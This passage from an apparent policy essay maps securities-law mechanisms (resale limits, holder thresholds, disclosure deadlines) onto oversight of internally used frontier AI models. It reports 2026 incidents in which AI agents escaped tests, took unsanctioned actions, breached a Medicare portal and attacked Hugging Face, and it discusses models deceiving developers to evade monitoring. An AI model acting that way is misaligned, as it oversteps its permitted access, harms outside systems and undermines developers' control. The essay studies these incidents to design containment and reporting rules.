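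The equivalent of a legend would be a label in the model's files, backed by technical controls. On the developer's computers, those controls can be stronger than anything available to an issuer. The controls are much weaker once a recipient holds the weights, because there is no register of owners, the recipient can delete the label, and a new copy works without anyone's consent. A promise not to copy the weights then has the same weakness as an investment letter. It would be safer to let recipients use a restricted model only through the developer's systems, or in facilities with comparable security.

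That also limits how far the law should imitate Rule 144A. A bank that sells restricted shares to a pension fund no longer has them, but a partner that sends weights to another partner keeps its own copy, which gives thieves two places to attack. Approved organisations could avoid this problem by sharing access through the developer, as long as the developer knew who the new users were.

The lesson of Regulation S, that restrictions should follow an asset abroad, applies more easily to AI. Otherwise, a developer could send a restricted model to a subsidiary in a country with no such rules and offer it back to customers at home over the internet. But Regulation S protects mainly American buyers and leaves most others to the laws of their own countries. A model running in California can harm someone in Australia, so the restriction should protect outsiders at home and abroad.

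### What a waiting period is for

Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, according to a commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and suggests that a law should start with 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the period.

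Rule 144 and Anthropic both make people wait, but for different reasons. An investor who has carried the risk of loss for six months probably did not buy the shares just to resell them, so the wait is evidence of the investor's intent. Nobody has to study the company during the wait. Anthropic's wait is meant to slow down a process, and it would do so even if everyone already trusted Anthropic's motives. A restricted model would need a wait for a third reason, to find its faults while few people are exposed to them. That works only if the developer uses the time to test and monitor the model.

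A 14-day wait would slow development only modestly. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems altogether, assumes six more generations of models before humans lose control and calculates that the policy would delay that loss by 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland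 also sees some value in practising such delays, which seems fair, since a company that has never paused the use of a new model may find it difficult to do so in a crisis.

The 14-day wait would do little about leakage, and Amodei does not present it as a remedy for that. It covers only one use of the model, so as worded it would let Anthropic give a new model to staff for other work, or even to customers, on the first day. Its main effect on leakage would be to delay when an internal model can shape its successors. It would not stop an agent from breaking out of a test during the wait. Most of the documented incidents happened during testing, so a wait full of intensive tests could be dangerous unless the tests are well contained.

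Under Rule 144, the holding period cannot start until the buyer has paid in full, a date that an outsider can check. Anthropic, by contrast, decides for itself when training has finished and whether a model advances the frontier. A less careful developer could leave a new model on a disk for the whole period and learn nothing about it. The Wheat Report considered a similar problem with a fixed three-year holding period, during which promoters might have "parked" the shares of dormant companies. That version of the rule would therefore have required the company to do real business throughout. For a restricted model, the holding period could count only days on which the developer tests or uses the model under monitoring.

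Six months would be too long a wait for AI models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff received it, and a long delay could use up much of a frontier model's commercial life. But developers took two months or more to discover some of the 2026 incidents, so a 14-day wait would have ended long before anyone knew of them. A period of 60 to 90 days is more plausible, at least until monitoring improves. The law could also let a developer finish earlier if it gives the regulator its full test results, just as the SEC sets a shorter wait for companies that file reports.

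### Lifting the restriction

A waiting period alone should not be enough to lift the restriction, because a developer could follow the fund's example, wait it out, and release a model the public still knows nothing about. The rule could also require the developer to publish test results for the version it plans to release, explain any unauthorised actions the model took during the wait, and give the regulator two weeks' notice before the restriction ends.

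The affiliate cap suggests a way to widen access gradually. Suppose a rule lets a model with 2,000 approved users double that number each month. The model would pass a million users after nine months (2,000 × 2⁹ = 1,024,000). With weekly doubling, it would take nine weeks. The slower schedule gives faults more time to appear while fewer people are affected, but developers would reasonably complain about the cost. A cap on users also would not restrict a single agent with permission to act on thousands of websites, so the rule should limit the model's connections as well.

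Rule 144's sales cap and notice requirement apply to affiliates for as long as they remain affiliates, however long they have held the shares, because they keep their influence over the company and their knowledge of its affairs. A developer is in a similar position while it runs a model, since it knows the most about the model and controls the safeguards. Its duties to monitor the model and report problems could therefore continue after the limits on approved users have ended.

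Rule 144 can work without an official approving each sale because a seller only has to count months and shares, but a model's safety can't be determined by counting. According to the passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei wants developers to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. He also wants the government to be able to block internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

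Lifland is probably right, but a law can still reduce the number of such judgment calls. Officials can check whether the waiting period has ended, whether the developer has published its results, and which systems the model can reach. They would then need judgment mainly to decide whether the test results are good enough.

### Models that act without a transfer

All the resale rules apply only when someone transfers an asset, but a model can act on outside systems while its developer keeps every copy. Written limits on recipients could not have stopped the research model at Hugging Face, because nobody outside OpenAI had received it. A critic could conclude that a restricted status addresses transfers but not the larger problem of models acting on outside systems.

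The critic is right about the transfer rules. The obvious fix is to treat a new connection like a new recipient. Before giving a model a password, internet access or a tool that acts on outside systems, the developer would have to meet conditions like those for giving the model to a new partner. This would cover the agent that Anthropic sent to randomly chosen web pages and the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, in which staff deliberately left internet access open. It would not cover models that find an unknown software flaw and escape through it, as OpenAI's did.

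Those cases need a duty of containment that begins when the developer first runs the model. The restricted status could include the conditions suggested earlier for the EU's research exclusion (limited connections, live monitoring and the ability to stop a test), so that they apply whatever the purpose of the work. Someone who did not build the test environment should also check that it is closed. Anthropic told Claude that its tests had no internet access when they did, and an independent check might have caught the mistake.

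Instructing a model to stay inside the developer's systems may be useful, but relying on that instruction for containment repeats the mistake of relying on investment letters. The history of Rule 144 also suggests that regulators should not spend much time on a model's motives. They can instead check whether the developer left the model a way out, just as the SEC can check how long a seller held a security without knowing the seller's intent.

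No list of precautions will be complete, so the developer should also have a general duty of reasonable care. Rule 502(d) imposes such a duty and names steps that satisfy it. For AI, following a list of steps should not automatically satisfy the duty, because what counts as reasonable changes with a model's abilities. A software sandbox might have been reasonable for a model that could not find new security flaws, but after the July breach it is harder to defend for one that can. The riskiest tests may need computers with no physical connection to the internet.

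Under a reasonable care standard, a court decides what care was required only after something has gone wrong, which brings back some of the uncertainty that Rule 144 removed. But a developer would at least know that omitting a listed precaution put it in breach, and would be uncertain only about what else it should have done.

Amodei also bases compensation on reasonable care. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that developers should be liable for harm caused by their own carelessness, even if they obeyed AI regulations. Mowshowitz agrees with keeping liability, and both think that it cannot ensure safety without regulation.

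Under a fault-based rule, someone harmed by a careful developer recovers nothing. The Securities Act is stricter about illegal unregistered sales, where a buyer can sue for a refund without proving that the seller was careless. The case for strict liability is even stronger when the victim is a stranger. The developer chose to run the model and benefits from it, while the victim had no say and may be unable to get the records that would prove carelessness. Strict liability could discourage some useful safety tests. But a developer that can afford to train a frontier model can probably insure against ordinary intrusions, so strict liability would mostly deter tests that risk a catastrophe, and developers should be somewhat hesitant to run those.

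Containment and compensation work poorly for dangerous findings, because a researcher can memorise them and leave. The developer would also need to limit who sees these findings and bind those people to confidentiality.

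## Thresholds: when size alone creates public duties

A private company can gain thousands of shareholders over the years as early investors and former employees lawfully sell their shares to others. Under Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, once the company's assets and number of shareholders pass set levels, it must report to the public much as a listed company does, even if it never made a public offering.

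Such a rule is a threshold because size alone triggers the duty. Thresholds are attractive for AI models that developers never release, since a duty triggered by release would never apply to them. But how well a threshold works depends largely on what it measures, and companies have learned to manage the number that Section 12(g) uses.

### What Section 12(g) requires

Before 1964, companies generally had to file regular public reports only if they had listed their shares on an exchange or registered a public offering. A company whose shares traded widely elsewhere could tell its shareholders very little. Congress added Section 12(g) to close that gap, using thresholds for assets and number of shareholders. According to notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the original thresholds were $1 million in assets and 750 holders of one class of shares, and the second fell to 500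 holders two years later. In 2011, according to McKinney's *Facebook and the Challenge of Staying Private*, the thresholds were $10 million and 500 holders.

In 2012 Congress passed the JOBS Act to help growing companies raise money, and it raised the number of holders. A company must now register if, on the last day of its fiscal year, it has total assets above $10 million and a class of shares with either:

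- 2,000 holders of any kind, or
- 500 holders who are not accredited investors.

The company has 120 days after the end of that year to file a registration statement, which takes effect within 60 days. A company that uses the calendar year and is over the threshold on December 31, 2026 would have until April 30, 2027. Once registered, it can deregister only if it falls below 300 holders, so buying out a few shareholders is not enough.

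The 2012 change was large. According to Widener Law, the SEC told Congress in October 2012 that about 87% of the companies reporting because of Section 12(g) would not have met the new threshold. The SEC's report also cited research suggesting that covering fewer companies was a good thing.

### Employees' shares and Rule 701

The JOBS Act also took most employee shareholders out of the count. A company can exclude people who received their shares under a compensation plan, provided the shares were exempt from registration. A company with 300 outside investors and 5,000 employees who hold such shares therefore counts only 300 holders. The SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements* added this exclusion to its rules in 2016. If an employee sells shares to an outsider, the buyer may count as a new holder.

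This looks odd after *Ralston Purina*, where the Supreme Court held that ordinary employees needed the law's protection. Rule 701 gives them some protection. It lets a private company pay its staff in shares or options without registering the securities, but above a set amount in any 12 months the company must give the recipients, though not the public, fuller disclosure, including financial statements and a description of the risks. That amount was $5 million when McKinney wrote, and the SEC raised it to $10 million in 2018.

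Rule 701 would carry over to AI quite well. A developer could be required to give its staff a model's test results once internal use passed a certain scale. The exclusion of employees from the shareholder count would not suit AI, because employees account for most internal use of a model. Their use can also put strangers at risk, whereas holding shares mainly risks their own money.

### One vehicle, one holder

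Section 12(g) counts "holders of record", the names in the company's books. Under Rule 12g5-1, set out in eCFR's *Definition of securities “held of record”*, a corporation, partnership, trust or other organisation counts as one holder, however many people have an interest in it. So does a broker that holds shares in its own name for its customers. The SEC first proposed to count those customers but dropped the idea, according to staff guidance in PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?* (2008). Counting the people behind an intermediary is called look-through.

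Suppose a company has $5 billion in assets and 1,700 holders of record, all accredited. It wants to raise $300 million from 600 wealthy investors. If it sells them shares directly, it has 2,300 holders and must register. If they instead invest through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up only to hold these shares, the count is 1,701, even though the same 600 people have invested the same $300 million. With ten such vehicles, the company could take money from 6,000 people and still have only 1,710 holders.

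Rule 12g5-1(b)(3) is meant to prevent this. If the company knows or has reason to know that a form of holding is "used primarily to circumvent" Section 12(g), the real owners count as holders of record. The company in the example would then have 2,300 holders of record.

The word "primarily" weakens the rule, because a vehicle can serve other purposes. McKinney lists stopping investors from selling early, giving one manager control of the whole stake and earning fees for that manager. The company also finds it easier to deal with one new shareholder. SEC staff told Congress in 2012 that the agency and private litigants had seldom invoked the rule. The staff thought the SEC's powers were adequate once someone had alerted it to an evasion, but admitted that evasion is hard to detect at the outset.

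### Goldman Sachs and Facebook

The best-known test of the rule came in January 2011, when Goldman Sachs offered its clients up to $1.5 billion of Facebook shares through a vehicle the bank would manage. Fortune (2011) reported that the vehicle might pool money from thousands of clients and still count as one investor. The SEC began asking whether such funds should count as one holder or many.

Goldman soon withdrew the offer to its American clients, but for a different reason. The bank blamed the level of media attention (Primack, 2011). Private offerings of this type could not involve general advertising, and the deal had by then been widely reported. Clients outside the United States still invested $1 billion through the fund, at a valuation of about $50 billion for the company (Facebook, 2011).

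The episode produced no ruling on whether the fund existed primarily to keep Facebook's holder count down. Goldman was charging a 4% placement fee, or $40 million on $1 billion, plus 5% of any gains, so it had a good reason to set up the fund regardless of Facebook's count. Facebook also said that it had expected to pass 500 holders in 2011 anyway and would start filing reports by April 30, 2012.

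Facebook had been managing its count in other ways for years. According to McKinney, it stopped giving new employees shares or options in 2007 and promised them future shares instead, and it got the SEC staff to agree not to apply Section 12(g) to those promises. In 2010 it banned current employees from selling and began charging $2,500 for each transfer. Some shareholders have also manipulated the count, giving small lots to many people to push a company over the threshold. Companies have responded by merging shares so that the smallest holders had to take cash. These tactics affected the count but not how much the public needed to know about the companies.

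### The notices from OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading AI developers have had the same trouble with special purpose vehicles (SPVs). OpenAI (2025) warns that any direct or indirect transfer of its equity without its written consent is void, including transfers through SPVs, digital tokens and contracts for future delivery. Anthropic (2026) requires board approval for transfers and does not let SPVs acquire its stock at all.

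The notices drew wide attention in May 2026, but both are older. OpenAI's page is dated July 16, 2025, and Anthropic first published its own on February 11, 2026. The law professor Anat Alon-Beck dates both to May 11, 2026, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles*. Anthropic's May version named eight trading platforms, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Two of them, Hiive and Forge, replied that they handle only transfers the issuer has approved. A later version names only one firm.

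Alon-Beck sees the notices as a clean-up before the companies list their shares. In this view, vehicles had let the companies raise money from thousands of people while keeping the number of holders of record small, and the companies objected only when a listing made the confusion over ownership a problem. Axios makes less of the notices, pointing out that most start-ups restrict transfers. It doubts that Anthropic will do much to enforce its rules, since the legal fights could delay a listing. Some vehicles only sign a contract with an approved shareholder, so the shares never change hands, and issuers can hardly police such contracts.

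The notices show how much control a company has over its number of holders, though they do not prove that either company used vehicles to stay under 2,000. A buyer whom the company refuses to recognise never enters its books and so is not counted, even if that buyer has paid someone a lot for a stake. The anti-evasion rule may not help, because a promoter who sets up a vehicle usually wants to sell access to a popular company and may never have thought about Section 12(g).

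Moini would add triggers that are harder for companies to manage, such as valuation, revenue or number of employees. He notes that a company could be worth $500 billion with only 200 institutional holders. These triggers would better reflect a company's importance, but would still give regulators little information about any model it runs internally.

### The lines in current AI law

AI laws mostly base their thresholds on training compute, the number of basic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the most heavily regulated class, and gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. Its duties on internal use apply only to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million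 in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same thresholds.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, adopted it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, and says that no research had found models above it to be especially dangerous. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which gets better results by computing for longer when answering a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

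Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it includes the work of generating training data, or a run that fails and has to start again. The AI Act's preamble counts the generation of training data, but other laws might not, so the same model could be over the threshold in one jurisdiction and under it in another. A harder case is a model that produces a more efficient design for its successor. The successor might need so little compute that it falls below the threshold, even though it is more capable than the original.

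SB 53's revenue threshold has a worse flaw for internal use, because it exempts the developer whose models are the most private. A laboratory funded by investors could train a model with more than 10^26 operations, use it only internally and sell nothing. With no revenue, it would not have to report on the risks of internal use.

Section 12(g)'s timetable would not work for AI either. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks, from late February to early April, before the company announced it. A count on December 31 would have missed the whole period, and a 120-day deadline would have been longer than the period itself. A threshold for internal use should therefore apply to any 30-day period, with a deadline of days rather than months. Section 12(g)'s gap between the entry and exit levels is worth copying, because a developer's internal use will rise and fall from month to month.

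### What else a rule could count

Kwon and Casper suggest two other approaches. One is to limit total inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs rather than when it is trained. The other is to use criteria based on what the system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. They think compute is easier to verify but may not track risk, while the functional criteria track risk better but depend on the developer's own reports.

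The table extends that comparison to seven quantities. The judgments in it are inferences.

| Quantity | Does it track exposure? | Can an outsider check it? | Can a developer split it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weakly. It is a rough guide to ability and ignores what the model can reach | Partly, from computing records | Yes, by training several smaller models |
| Revenue | Hardly at all for internal use | Yes, from audited accounts | Not easily, if affiliates count together |
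| Research spending | Weakly | Mostly, though companies can dispute what counts as research | Not easily, if affiliates count together |
| Internal inference compute | Partly. More work means more chances for something to go wrong | Yes, from meters and cloud bills | Yes, among variants and affiliates |
| Users | For access, but not for actions | Yes, from lists of accounts | Yes, through shared accounts |
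| Permissions | Closely for actions | Partly, by inspection, but they can change daily | Yes, among agents that pass work to each other |
| Reliance | Closely for outputs | Poorly | Yes, by calling the model's decisions "advice" |

Counting users has the same defect as counting holders of record. Project Glasswing has about 200 partner organisations, but a partner the size of Microsoft could give the model to thousands of people. Anthropic's verification programme already applies its user limits to the people within each approved organisation. A rule on internal use should go further and count agents, because one employee with one account can start thousands of them.

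Inference compute has a different weakness, which is that it does not show how often models misbehave. Claude broke into outside systems in about one in 23,500 of the test runs that Anthropic reviewed. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the institute counted a wider range of behaviour and the tasks differed, but the second is almost 2,000 times the first. A regulator who knew only how much work the models had done would have focused on the wrong tests.

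Permissions therefore deserve the most weight, even though they are hard to check. They also need a much lower threshold than the other quantities. A single agent broke into the Medicare portal, so a rule that started at 1,000 agents with internet access would have applied too late. For permission to act on outside systems, the right threshold may be one agent, which would cover every developer that grants such permission.

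Reliance matters most where a model writes or reviews the code of a public product, but it is the hardest to express as a number. A developer could truthfully report that a person approves every change even if that person spent four seconds on each one.

### Splitting one model four ways

Suppose a law applies when internal use exceeds 10^24 operations in 30 days. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter (a number set during training) for each token (a word or part of one). A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token therefore needs about 10^12 operations per token, so the limit allows about 10^12 tokens. An agent that processes 100 tokens a second handles about 260 million in 30 days, so the limit corresponds to roughly 3,900 agents running continuously.

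A developer runs 13,900 such agents, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations. It divides the work equally among four variants of the model, one each for coding, experiments, training data and code review. It then splits each variant's work equally among four affiliated companies.

| What the law adds together | Largest total in 30 days | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each variant in each company counts separately) | 0.225 × 10^24 | No |
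| All variants within one company | 0.9 × 10^24 | No |
| One variant across all the companies | 0.9 × 10^24 | No |
| All variants across all the companies | 3.6 × 10^24 | Yes |

A legislature that thought only of affiliates, or only of variants, would miss a developer at more than three times the limit.

It would be better to combine the totals automatically, as SB 53 does with affiliates' revenue, than to copy Rule 12g5-1(b)(3) and combine them only if the developer had split the work primarily to avoid the limit. The Facebook episode shows that an anti-evasion rule can settle little when an arrangement has several purposes. The developer would say, perhaps truthfully, that specialised variants perform better and that its affiliates exist for tax reasons.

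It is still unclear which models are variants of each other. Fine-tuned versions share most of their weights, but a distilled successor has its own. The simplest answer is to add up the internal work of all general-purpose models in a corporate group, including work that contractors do for the group. Some harmless work would then count towards the limit, which is acceptable if crossing it only obliges the developer to report. This approach would also help define the "extensive" internal use that the state laws leave undefined.

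### Companies or models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

They mainly argue that much of the danger lies in how a company operates. It might guard a valuable algorithm badly or fail to vet new employees, and a rule about models would cover neither. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one example, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge, and either might pass a test alone.

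A rule that applies to companies also does not have to define what counts as a new model. The developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in whatever it was training, storing or using. This suits internal use because internal models change constantly and may never have a release date.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a threshold based on dangerous abilities instead of spending would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. A spending threshold does not create this incentive, because a company cannot avoid learning what it spends.

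The false tip to the Philadelphia police supports the case for regulating developers rather than individual models. A threshold meant to capture frontier models would probably have left out Claude Haiku 4.5, while a rule that covered Anthropic would have covered everything the company ran.

A developer might try to divide its spending among several companies, as in the example above. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for instance through banking law's tests of common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for affiliates but less so for a group of independent companies that each spend $400 million and share their results, though competition makes such a group unlikely.

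The more serious objection, which they acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less. Spending also doesn't measure exposure. A company that spends $2 billion and tests its models on isolated computers would have the same duties as one that spends the same amount and leaves a route to the internet open.

Both objections are weaker if spending determines only which companies must register. Under Section 12(g), a company counts its own holders and must file without being asked, so the SEC does not have to find it first. A developer above the spending line would likewise have to register with a regulator and measure its internal inference compute and its models' permissions. Those measurements would determine which internal uses needed closer supervision. This two-step design is an inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a different design, in which a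 single model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the rules.

Even so, the threshold would exclude some of the organisations that lost control of agents in 2026, including the UK AI Security Institute and presumably the partner that built Anthropic's faulty tests. Lowering it far enough to include them would also cover thousands of ordinary software companies. It would be easier to cover these organisations, whatever their size, through the conditions suggested earlier for sharing a model with evaluators.

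The spending line would also need regular revision. Inflation has gradually brought more people over the fixed dollar limits for accredited investors, but a fixed line for AI could cover fewer developers over time. If the cost of training a dangerous model falls from $1 billion to $100 million, the line will miss developers it was meant to cover.

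## Leaks as triggers: which event should create which duty

An organisation too small to cross any threshold can still lose control of an agent, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July. Triggers can cover such cases, because they are events that create a duty whatever the organisation's size. Securities law has several triggers for when something private gets out, and California, New York and the EU have set incident deadlines for AI. The AI deadlines start only once a developer has noticed something, so they are less strict than they look. The California and New York laws also cover so few events that they would probably not have required a report of any 2026 incident described so far.

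### When an issuer breaks the conditions of its exemption

An issuer that breaks a condition of its exemption may have sold unregistered securities illegally. If so, Section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act lets each buyer return the shares and recover the price with interest, minus any income the shares have paid. Buyers do not have to show that the breach caused their loss, but they normally have only a year to sue.

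Suppose a company relies on Rule 506(b) to sell shares to 50 people for $100,000 each. All are accredited investors except one, a dentist. The company must therefore give the dentist prescribed information about the business, but it accidentally leaves out one financial statement. If the company lost its exemption for the whole sale because of that mistake, all 50 buyers could demand refunds totaling $5 million plus interest, even though 49 of them had no right to the missing statement. They would want refunds if the shares had lost most of their value.

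Rule 508 prevents this. CertFuel's *Insignificant Deviations From Regulation D*, a guide for people taking securities exams, explains what an issuer must show to keep its exemption for a particular buyer:

- the broken condition was not directly intended to protect that buyer;
- the failure was insignificant for the offering as a whole;
- the issuer made a reasonable, good-faith attempt to comply.

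The company could therefore keep its exemption for the 49, but it might owe the dentist a refund. Three failures never count as insignificant: advertising to the general public where the exemption forbids it, selling to more than 35 non-accredited buyers, and exceeding the dollar limit in Rule 504, an exemption for smaller offerings. Each lets a sale grow beyond what the exemption was meant for. Even when Rule 508 protects an issuer from its buyers' claims, the SEC can take action over the breach, under a provision reproduced in FindLaw's *Insignificant deviations from a term, condition or requirement of Regulation D*.

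Refunds are an effective sanction because buyers whose investments have lost money have the strongest reason to look for a breach. Strangers harmed by an AI model can claim compensation for damage, but they bought nothing that could be refunded. Loss of the exemption suits AI better. A developer whose model leaked would owe the duties it had avoided by keeping the model internal, with something like Rule 508 to excuse trivial lapses.

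### Telling a few people before everyone else

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") stops public companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. Under eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, the duty to inform the public arises when a company gives material non-public information to brokers, investment advisers, funds or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. If the disclosure was intentional, the company must tell the public at the same time. If an executive let the information slip at a dinner with analysts, the company must publish it promptly, which normally means within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the mistake.

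The rule does not apply when the recipient owes the company a duty of confidence, as its lawyers do, or expressly agrees to keep the information secret. An AI version would need a similar exception. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses in cryptography before they told the public, and a rule that made them publish everything immediately would have helped attackers.

But the exception would be dangerous if it also applied to victims. A developer could offer a hacked company a full technical briefing in return for silence, and nobody else would learn that the model had escaped. Confidentiality should therefore cover details that could help an attacker, but not the fact that an incident happened.

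### Four business days to report a cyber incident

Public companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form, which the SEC adopted in 2023, requires a company to describe a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. The company must make that determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The US Attorney General, not the company, decides whether to postpone a filing that would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and the delay expires unless the Attorney General renews it.

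Item 1.05 covers incidents that affect the company's own systems. If an AI agent broke into a listed company, that company might have to file a report while the agent's developer might not. An AI rule should put the reporting duty on the developer, which has the records of what the agent did and may be the only party that knows about the break-in.

Trade associations want to abolish Item 1.05. In a joint letter, SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, argued that older disclosure rules are adequate for material incidents. According to LexBlog, the associations believe that Item 1.05 makes companies disclose incidents too early and exposes them to lawsuits over incomplete filings. Without Item 1.05, companies would still describe material incidents in their periodic reports and could report them voluntarily under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K.

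Another SEC proposal weakens the argument about periodic reports. Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* describes a plan to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter, with a deadline of 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends. A company using the calendar year could then wait until mid-August to mention an incident from early January. With less frequent scheduled reports, investors would depend more on notices triggered by events.

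### Deadlines in the AI rules

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Only through anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 |
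| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that such an incident has happened, or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority | Only through anonymised yearly information, from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office | The Code requires no public notice |
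| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company determines that the incident is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing | Yes, unless the Attorney General delays it |

The EU's scale is the most detailed. The law firm BCLP lists a reporting deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation concerned with responsible AI, explains that for critical infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough to trigger the duty. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The scale's weakness is that lawyers still dispute whether EU law covers a model in internal testing.

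The state deadlines matter less than the state definition. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts only these events as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident;
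- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer that discovered that someone had stolen its best model would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. By then, the thief might have had the weights for months. The false murder tip, the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so only the last category could have applied to them. For Hugging Face, California would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, and that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

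The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies this definition, but it did not apply to any of these incidents because it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Congress may override both state laws. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

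The AI rules in the table send reports to an authority, but none requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its model entered. California can pass reports on to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California, SB 53 would not have ensured that the Australian government was told. RAISE also gives victims no right to sue for violations, whereas a buyer in an illegal share sale can sue directly.

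### Two breaches and four clocks

The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches show how little a deadline achieves when it starts at discovery. The table below assumes that all four rules covered both breaches, which makes the rules look more effective than they may be. For Medicare, the clock starts on August 12, the latest date on which OpenAI's security team could have first recorded the incident. For Hugging Face, it starts on July 20, when staff connected an alert to the company. The table also favors Item 1.05 by assuming an immediate finding that the incident was material.

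| Clock | Medicare deadline | Days after the breach | Hugging Face deadline | Days after the breach began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE, 72 hours | August 15 | 57 | July 23 | 14 |
| EU Code, 5 days | August 17 | 59 | July 25 | 16 |
| Item 1.05, 4 business days | August 18 | 60 | July 24 | 15 |
| SB 53, 15 days | August 27 | 69 | August 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI's actual notice or disclosure | September 10 | 83 | July 21 | 12 |

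Even the shortest notification deadline would have left Services Australia uninformed for up to 57 days, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach. But the agency would have known 26 days sooner, which matters because anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI explained in an email quoted by Information Age that the server would carry out instructions sent through a public page without an account or password. OpenAI knew about this flaw for four weeks before the agency did. Services Australia had already begun strengthening its defences when it confirmed the flaw on September 15.

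OpenAI said it waited those four weeks because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the company now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised to help develop better ways of disclosing such incidents. A rule requiring a short first notice, with details to follow, would have removed this reason for waiting.

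The choice of triggering event can matter much more than the length of the deadline. In the Hugging Face case, the deadlines would have changed nothing, because OpenAI disclosed its role before any of them expired. But if a 72-hour deadline had started when an OpenAI team noticed the unapproved internet connection in late May, a regulator would have received notice at least five weeks before the attack. The regulator might have ignored it, but someone at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why a model in testing could reach the internet.

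### A duty to look

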